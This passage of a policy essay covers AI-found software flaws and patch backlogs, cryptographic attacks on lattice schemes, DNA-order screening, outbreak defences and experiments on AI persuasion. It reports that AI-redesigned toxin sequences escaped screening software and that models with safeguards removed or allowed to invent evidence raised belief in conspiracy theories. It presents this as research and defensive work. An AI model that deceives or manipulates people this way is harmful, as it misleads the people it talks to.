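Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 more of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 23 a week, while Anthropic reported about 150 new ones a week. At that pace, maintainers would have needed almost four years to fix the 4,458 flaws still open, even if Anthropic had reported no more. That estimate is too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory, and because some of the reports are wrong. But even one year would be longer than most estimates of the lead over open-weight models. With so few repairs, the simple model of flaw-finding in the previous section implies that better search by both sides helps attackers.

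Anthropic gives a more encouraging figure, an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. But that average can only cover flaws already patched, of which there were 75 in May, so it is a poor guide to how long the 455 still unpatched would take.

A maintainer who receives a report must work out whether the flaw matters in that project, change the code without breaking the programs that depend on it, and test and release a new version. Many maintainers do this unpaid. By May, maintainers were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches.

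Some projects want the reports faster. Earlier in 2026, while Anthropic was still checking and submitting its first Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla told Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Anthropic eventually submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148. Unlike most open-source projects, Mozilla has paid engineers who can sort through unchecked reports.

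In October, Anthropic began offering other projects a similar choice through OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who ask for them, with no human check. By then, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

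Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. According to VulnCheck, the project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still waiting. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the testers' results, because a bug can be real but harmless, for example if no attacker can reach the faulty code. A maintainer is usually in the best position to know this. The testers' findings also came from 48 projects, of which curl is only one.

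The scanner shifts work from Anthropic to the maintainers. Anthropic says it is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. This is sensible, because more reports would put a struggling team further behind, but it means the scanner does nothing for the projects with the worst backlogs.

### Could AI write the repairs too?

Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, finds flaws in a customer's code and can propose fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November. Many of the flaws customers patched may have been minor, but Anthropic plausibly attributes the speed to customers repairing their own code instead of reporting flaws to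 volunteers and waiting.

Other companies have built similar tools. OpenAI launched one called Aardvark in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and repair flaws, according to TechInformed. Google's CodeMender, also announced in 2025, writes a patch and tests whether it removes the flaw without breaking the program. A person then reviews the patch.

Human review of patches is hard to skip because, although tests can show that the original attack no longer works and that the program still does what the tests cover, they can't show that the patch has closed every way of reaching the flaw or that it hasn't introduced another. The AI scanning and patching scheme that Anthropic announced in August required a person to review and approve every patch (TNW, 2026). So AI can do much of the patch writing, but maintainers still have a queue of patches to review.

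Including evidence with a report can shorten that queue. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another widely used encryption library, says that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it immediately. The exploit would also be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Anthropic has also put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security. The fund's grants pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack. These designs could matter most in the long run. Many of the flaws in Anthropic's public list are memory errors, such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it. Programmers can prevent most of these errors, including ones nobody has found yet, by rewriting the code in a language that checks every access to memory. But rewriting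 a large program can take years.

### Who gets early access?

A repair to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people outside Glasswing. This is the best argument for giving a dangerous model first to the organisations whose code everyone else uses. Giving them early access helps much less with software that a contractor wrote for one water company, because nobody at Apple or Microsoft will look for flaws in it.

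Some of the benefit also stays with the partners. At one partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which protected the bank and its customer but did not help banks without access to the model.

Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Wider access can protect more software, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse the access or let someone steal it. In its May update, Anthropic said it had not released such models to the public because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

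The other way to favour defenders is to release a model with restrictions on hacking and lift some of them for people who can show that they do legitimate security work. Anthropic does this with its public models through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly gives approved defenders a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version. This can reach far more defenders than a list of partners, but anyone can use the public version, so it works only if that version's safeguards hold. Approval also has to be quick. Hugging Face could not get adequate frontier models when it was under attack, and approval a month later would have helped little.

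### What can attackers learn from disclosure?

Anthropic can't get a flaw fixed without telling somebody about it, which can help attackers. As the previous section explained, they can work backwards from a published fix. The 90-day convention adds to the danger because it allows the finder to publish even if the maintainers have done nothing. The deadline is meant to put pressure on maintainers, and it works well when they have a handful of reports. With thousands of open reports, attackers could end up reading descriptions of flaws that no one has had time to fix. Anthropic does not apply the deadline to scanner reports it hasn't validated, which avoids this problem but also removes the pressure.

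Waiting to report flaws is also dangerous. The 827 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported in May would have been very valuable to anyone who stole the list. Attackers can probably also find these flaws themselves, since other defenders seem to be finding them independently. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that another security firm, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

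So far VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic. One of them, in the publishing platform Ghost, let attackers read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck thinks the low number undermines Anthropic's warnings about the danger, but the number alone doesn't show whether Glasswing worked as intended, the flaws were never much use to attackers, or most of the attacks went unnoticed.

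### Some weaknesses take years to repair

wolfSSL's maintainers could fix their flaw because it was a mistake in their code. If the mathematics behind an encryption standard fails, every correct implementation has the same weakness, and the only full remedy is to switch to different mathematics.

Governments and companies are already partway through a switch of this kind. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, the encryption that protects much of the internet's traffic. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, including ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The security of both depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. The designers chose lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the schemes more efficient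 but may give an attacker something to exploit.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. As the problems get larger, the work it needs grows much more slowly than with earlier methods. But at real key sizes, the algorithm is "still dramatically slower" than existing attacks, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

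The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, agrees that the attack falls far short of breaking either ML-KEM or ML-DSA. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the panel's reasoning, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions. The size of a lattice in these schemes depends on the size of each structured block (*n*) and the number of blocks (*k*). The new algorithm gains its advantage as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and increase *k* to become more secure.

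The panel expects people to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic calls the result "a limited signal" that someone may later find weaknesses in structured lattices. For now, the panel advises everyone to keep switching to post-quantum encryption, because breaking existing encryption would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also left its advice unchanged, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

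If an improved version did work, however, a remedy might take about as long as the current switch to post-quantum encryption. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the American government's deadlines as the end of 2030 for key agreement in its most important systems, the end of 2031 for signatures, and 2035 for everything else. The switch is slow partly because many applications and devices contain their own copy of the encryption code, and somebody has to update each one. Even after the switch, the new encryption can't protect messages that an attacker recorded earlier and kept until a suitable quantum computer existed.

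A lead of a few months is far too short for this. The leader would have some extra time, because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to carry out such an attack. But if it published the weakness, it would show hostile governments which recorded messages were worth keeping. If it kept quiet, everyone else would go on installing the weak standard, and a rival might find the same weakness. Rivals are already working in this area. IT-Administrator mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that are designed for ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

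It is much better to prepare for a failure before anyone finds one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the panel advised combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them, and building systems that can quickly switch schemes. The new attack does not affect SLH-DSA, an existing alternative for signatures.

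A leader can also look for weaknesses in a proposed standard before people adopt it. In July, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. The encryption company Keyfactor reports that HAWK is no longer under consideration. No organisation has to replace HAWK, because it never became a standard.

The November disclosure also showed how hard it would be to keep a real break secret. Anthropic gave its results to several members of the panel on 16 November. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that ten days later *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Rumours spread among cryptocurrency investors over the following weekend, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, reassured them on his own initiative that the result did not affect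 Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". If the attack had worked on real systems, Anthropic would have had to tell many more people than a few cryptographers, and they would have had to keep it secret until organisations had replaced their encryption.

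## Can the leader help protect people from engineered diseases?

Replacing an encryption standard takes years, but the replacement is software, and owners can install much of it on machines they already have. To protect people from a new virus, by contrast, somebody has to develop a vaccine, test it, persuade regulators to approve it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people, while those already infected go on infecting others.

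Looking for weaknesses in advance is also less useful in biology than in software. When Claude Mythos finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can fix it. If a model discovered how to make a virus more dangerous, nobody could fix the weakness in the human body that the virus would exploit, and the discovery could help someone make a weapon.

But an attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make a virus, whereas a program that breaks into networks can be copied at almost no cost. Defenders therefore have some chance of stopping an attack before anyone falls ill, and further chances to limit the spread of the disease. Magma has no hospitals or vaccine factories, so it would mostly contribute its models, money and influence with governments.

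### How much does AI help a novice?

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was a type used in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. All of them could use the ordinary internet, including YouTube, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

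The main outcome was succeeding at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial can't show much about the main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or multiplying it by 2.6.

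Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

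The trial doesn't show how dangerous AI is now, partly because the models it tested are more than a year old. AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But the models in the trial had also done well on biology tests, and the novices still struggled to get useful help from them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that are hard for a beginner to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. So neither a 2026 model's high test score nor the 2025 trial results can prove whether that model would help a novice.

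The trial also measured how ordinary volunteers did on average, and an attacker may be more determined or better trained. Participants could use the models only during their four-hour sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. A trained biologist could ask better questions and spot more wrong answers. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also did each task separately and never had to carry out the whole process. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

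In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". They asked Congress to require every company that makes synthetic DNA to screen its orders.

### Screening DNA orders

In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). By the mid-2000s, private developers had written software that DNA suppliers could use to compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, the supplier looks into who the customer is and why they want the sequence. Many customers have good reasons, such as developing a vaccine.

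Screening that compares sequences catches a dangerous order only if it resembles something in the database. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this screening as a limited test for known threats and their close variants. The screening can also flag harmless sequences just because they come from a regulated organism.

AI makes this weakness worse. A gene is an instruction for building a protein, and what a protein does depends largely on its shape. Very different sequences can produce similar shapes. AI design tools can find these alternative sequences, which is useful for developing medicines, but it means a redesigned toxin might keep its shape while its sequence no longer resembles the known one.

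*The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether redesigned proteins could get past the screening software. Microsoft researchers led the study, which appeared in *Science*. The team used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 DNA sequences for variants of 72 legally controlled proteins. They ran the sequences through the software and did not manufacture any of them.

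eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one screening tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. Jake Beal, whose team makes one of the tools, had a worse result when he tried 10,000 variants of a single toxin. Almost nothing was caught, he told The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The researchers handled the problem as security experts handle a newly discovered software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked in secret for ten months with DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations to find ways to test the tools and to develop patches that improved them. They disclosed the problem publicly only after suppliers had widely adopted the patches.

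After the repairs, the tools detected an average of 72% of the variants, according to eWeek. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average of 97%, but only for variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein. These variants matter most, because a toxin that no longer works is harmless. The 97% is therefore the better measure of safety if the predictions are right, but the team could not confirm them without making the proteins.

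Some laboratory evidence is reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. These suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that still works and escapes the repaired software.

The same paper describes a harder test, in which the repaired tools had to recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of the DNA that encodes them. Two of the four tools did this reliably with pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, without further changes. The other two did better after they were upgraded. The test used only sequences that at least three of the tools had already detected at full length, so it shows little about sequences that had previously escaped detection.

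The tools will need more repairs as AI gets better at designing proteins that resemble nothing in nature. Software that predicts what a sequence does would be a lasting remedy, but Wittmann and colleagues judge that none is ready for use.

Publishing the study raised a problem similar to Glasswing's. Other scientists needed the data to check and extend the work, but an attacker could use it too. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. Scientists who want the more sensitive material must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and state their identity and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. *Science* formally endorsed this arrangement, and Microsoft believes it is the first leading journal to do so.

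### A ten-month repair and a twenty-year rule

Ten months is fast for public health, but it would still fail the timing test if the lead were four to eight months. In this case defenders had no lead, because the design tools were already public. They had to rely on secrecy and hope that no attacker had noticed the same weakness.

A leader with a new protein-design model could do better by testing the screening software against it before releasing the model. The next repair should also take less time, because the researchers now have test methods and working relationships with the suppliers.

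Making suppliers screen has taken much longer. In 2006, official advisers urged the US government to require federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen. According to *Is that DNA dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the government took 18 years to act. The Trump administration dropped the resulting framework in 2025 and issued its replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Even if a leader had discovered the danger on the day the White House issued the policy, it would have had to wait eleven months for the policy to take full effect, which is longer than its likely lead.

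The policy is much stronger than the framework it replaces. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms. DNA suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with NIST-verified software, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

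However, the policy applies only to recipients of federal research money, so a private buyer can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains why voluntary rules have not solved this. His company makes synthetic DNA and screens its orders, which costs money, delays some deliveries and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips the checks may win that customer.

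The checks need not be expensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order to verify customers, though it also calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. AI might reduce the cost further by gathering evidence about a customer for a person to review. But AI can't make an unwilling supplier screen. NTI wants Congress to require screening by every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, and bills in both chambers would partly do this.

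Even a good American law would leave many suppliers outside its direct reach. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and a customer refused in one country could try another. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could influence foreign suppliers by requiring them to screen if they want to sell to its market. Suppliers that don't want American customers would still have no commercial reason from this rule to screen, and one such supplier could be enough for an attacker.

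### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past screening, the next chance to limit the damage comes when people start to fall ill. Most medical tests detect a particular pathogen, so they may miss a redesigned one. Sequencing can detect it even if nobody knows in advance what to look for. A laboratory takes a sample, perhaps from sewage or travellers' nasal swabs, reads the genetic material in it, and looks for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common.

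Detecting an outbreak a few days sooner can make a large difference. If infections double every three days, for example, an outbreak caught ten days sooner has about a tenth as many infections. Health workers then have far fewer contacts to trace, and everyone else has more time to find a mask.

AI can speed up the analysis of sewage samples by picking out suspicious genetic fragments from the genetic material of a vast number of harmless organisms. It may also improve the samples. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes proteins designed to capture and concentrate a biological agent so that a test can find it more easily.

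Someone still has to collect the samples every day, take them to a laboratory and pay for the sequencing. A city with a suitable laboratory could probably start within months, while a country without one would need to buy equipment and train staff first. An early warning also helps only if officials act on it, and they may hesitate when the evidence is an unusual genetic sequence in sewage and nobody is in hospital yet.

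### Masks and cleaner air

Respirators and air filters work even if no one has identified the virus. An N95 respirator has to filter out at least 95% of test particles. A virus can't evolve or be redesigned to get past a filter the way it can escape a vaccine. Respirators and filters protect only against airborne diseases, not against those spread through food or water.

A standard formula for airborne infection, the Wells–Riley model, shows how much cleaner air can do. A person's chance of infection is

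*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*d*),

where *d* is the average number of infectious doses they breathe in. Suppose someone spends long enough in a room with an infected person for *d* to equal 1. Their chance of infection is 63%. If filters and ventilation supply five times as much clean air, *d* falls to 0.2 and the chance to 18%. If the person also wears a respirator that stops 90% of what remains, *d* falls to 0.02 and the chance to 2%.

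The formula assumes that the air in the room is evenly mixed. Someone talking face to face with an infected person breathes in much more of the pathogen than average, so filters in the ceiling protect them less than the formula predicts. A respirator helps them if it fits and they keep it on.

AI can do little to speed this up. It might suggest better filter materials or work out which buildings to improve first, but factories have to make the equipment and workers have to install it. A government can stockpile respirators within a few months if factories have spare capacity, but improving the air in most schools, offices and hospitals would take years. A leader can use its lead to get respirators stockpiled, but work on buildings has to start long before any model is dangerous.

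### Vaccines and treatments

The first covid vaccines show where AI could save time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna had a vaccine design within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Most of those eleven months went on trials, manufacturing and regulatory review, so an AI system that designed a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved little time.

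AI could help more with treatments, or with a virus that nobody knows how to vaccinate against. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that researchers have already designed proteins that attach to influenza and to the virus that causes covid. Such proteins might become medicines, but doctors would still need to know that they were safe and worked in people.

The leader's head start also doesn't directly help with developing a vaccine against a particular engineered virus, because scientists usually can't begin until someone has identified the virus. But the leader can help prepare for a whole family of viruses beforehand, for example by supporting prototype vaccines, spare factory capacity and trial plans that regulators have already approved, so that less work would remain when an outbreak began.

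### Who pays?

Developers have paid for some of this work. Microsoft's researchers helped repair the screening software, and the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the data-sharing scheme permanently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, partly funded the novice trial. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial helps with planning by measuring the danger, but it doesn't protect anyone directly.

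Supporting compulsory screening costs the developers much less, and it is no substitute for paying for defences. ChinaTalk observes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI companies. That doesn't make the proposal self-serving, since leaders of American DNA companies signed the same letter, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

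A developer could make a large difference to the security of DNA synthesis with a modest sum, because so few people work on it. The think tank IFP counts fewer than 50 worldwide who do so full-time. If each additional person cost $200,000 a year, a developer could double that number for about $10 million a year, less than a third of what Anthropic has given in credits for open-source software security.

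IFP argues for speeding up defences while delaying malicious people's access to the most dangerous abilities. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, an October 2026 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, similarly calls for paying at least as much attention to how AI can improve biosecurity as to how AI threatens it. A developer could act on this by tying its spending to what its models can do. For example, it might promise a share of a model's revenue to biological defence if tests showed that the model gave novices substantial help in a laboratory.

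That would make companies pay towards reducing a danger they had increased. But money provided only after a model has passed a test would be too late for measures that take longer than the lead, such as improving buildings. The developer would have to commit funds for those when forecasts showed that the ability was coming. Someone other than the developer should run the tests, because a developer could save money by deciding that its own model was harmless.

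### Can defence keep up?

The case for optimism depends mainly on the physical barriers, such as clean air and good respirators. An attacker with a better AI model may be able to design a toxin that screening misses or a virus that escapes a vaccine, and defenders would then have to update those defences. Physical barriers don't have to be redesigned for each new toxin or virus, so if enough people had them, further improvements in the attacker's model would do much less harm. If the speculative ratings discussed earlier don't account for this, they overstate how strongly biological conflict favours the attacker.

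The difficulty is getting the barriers to enough people. Suppose each infected person would normally infect *R* others, barriers cover a share *c* of the situations in which this happens, and they prevent a share *e* of the infections there. Each infected person then infects

*R*(1 − *ce*)

others on average, and the outbreak shrinks only if this is below 1. If *R* is 3 and the barriers are 80% effective, they have to cover more than 83% of those situations. Many infections happen at home, where few people would wear a respirator all day, so coverage that high would be very hard to achieve. Many people would also refuse to wear one, or stop after a few weeks.

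Partial coverage still helps. With *c* at one half, each person infects 1.8 others instead of 3, so the outbreak keeps growing. But in the tenth round of infection, one original case leads to about 360 new cases instead of about 59,000. The slower spread could give scientists time to develop a vaccine and keep hospitals from filling up.

Average levels of protection can also look high while many people have none. At the end of 2021, a year after the first covid vaccines, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Respirators and filters could be distributed just as unevenly, since rich countries would buy first in an emergency. A leader with a few months and a limited budget might therefore do the most good by buying reusable respirators in advance for health workers and for the people who keep water, power and food supplies running, including those in countries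 that can't afford them. This would not stop an outbreak, but it would reduce deaths caused by hospitals without staff or cities without clean water.

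## Can people and institutions be made harder to manipulate and quicker to recover?

Suppose attackers shut down the computers that control a city's water pumps and send residents thousands of messages claiming that someone has poisoned the supply. The harm depends partly on whether residents believe the messages, whether the mayor and the water company can agree within a few hours on what to tell people despite conflicting reports, and whether engineers can run the pumps by hand until the computers work again.

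"Resilience" can mean resisting manipulation, judging well together under pressure, or keeping essential services running. A city can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, well-trained engineers are little help if the mayor believes false messages and orders them to shut off clean water.

### What can people change once the AI exists?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer gives a model an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restricting models acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes the models as given and acts on the other three. People can avoid the dangerous use by making it harder or more costly, defend against it to reduce the initial harm, or remedy that harm before it has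 wider effects.

For example, an AI system posing as the local election office could text thousands of voters two days before a vote to say that their polling station has moved. To avoid this, a government can make such impersonation a crime, and platforms can require proof that a real person is behind each account. Some messages will still arrive, and the defence against them is for voters to know already that the office never announces changes by text, and for platforms to detect and label the fakes. As a remedy for those who still go to the wrong place, officials can keep polling stations open late, investigate in public and, in the worst case, hold the election again. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, though Bernardi and colleagues advise caution about doing so.

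These measures have drawbacks. Requiring proof of identity makes it harder to criticise a government anonymously. If officials constantly warn that any recording may be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

### How persuasive is AI?

The best evidence on the threat comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in which almost 7,000 people talked to leading AI models or to human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

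The human persuaders had good reason to try hard because the best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
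|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did not become clearly more persuasive, and the AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

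When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 290 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI probably did better at full speed because it fit more facts, or what looked like facts, into each conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and 12 when slowed. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

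A messaging platform could use this result by limiting how much an automated account can write to one person. But an attacker could avoid the limit by using a separate website or app. Even a slowed AI argues as well as a coached champion, and it can talk to a million people at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

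Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. This is reassuring about slow shifts in public opinion, but an attacker who wants to swing an election can wait until the last week before the vote to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

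The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Many people would ignore a stranger who wanted to argue for 14 minutes, and an AI might do worse against a friend or family doctor they already trust.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes responding to what each person had written, whereas someone writing a leaflet has to guess what readers find convincing.

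In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than it did among people who talked to the AI about something else. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with the first group after two months and found no sign that the effect had faded. They corrected their data in September 2026, and the archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, now lists 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The main finding, a fall of about 20% that lasts two months, is unchanged.

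It is less clear whether debunking chatbots would reach the people most at risk. Participants who said a theory was extremely important to their view of the world moved by only about 6 points, and those with less trust in AI and in institutions also tended to move less. Everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a committed believer has little reason to open such a chatbot.

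Later studies suggest that the arguments matter more than who seems to be making them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. A health service could therefore be open about using a chatbot and still change some minds, even if the label weakens the effect.

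### The owner of the tool

AI can persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory, not only to doubt one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which almost 4,000 Americans named a theory they were unsure about and an AI argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions.

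Participants in the first experiment also thought the AI promoting the conspiracy made better arguments and told them more that was new, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. So a chatbot's popularity is poor evidence that it tells the truth.

A model's owner can change its behaviour with a short instruction. When the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and it still lowered belief by about as much as before. They then tested newer models that had their developers' normal safeguards but were given permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the conspiracies, and belief fell by 14 points.

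A developer can evidently build a model that favours accurate beliefs, but users can't easily tell whether the developer has done so or will change the model's instructions next month. Users of a government's official fact-checking chatbot have the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every political campaign could use the best AI, its developer could still help one side by choosing which positions the model will argue for. Anyone who offers such a tool to the public should at least publish its instructions and let outsiders test it.

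Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also followed each conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory with a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims. People ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In a mock social media exercise, arguing against a conspiracy theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points. But the researchers knew exactly what the AI had said and could correct it immediately, whereas someone misled by an AI in a private chat may never receive a correction.

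### Would warnings help?

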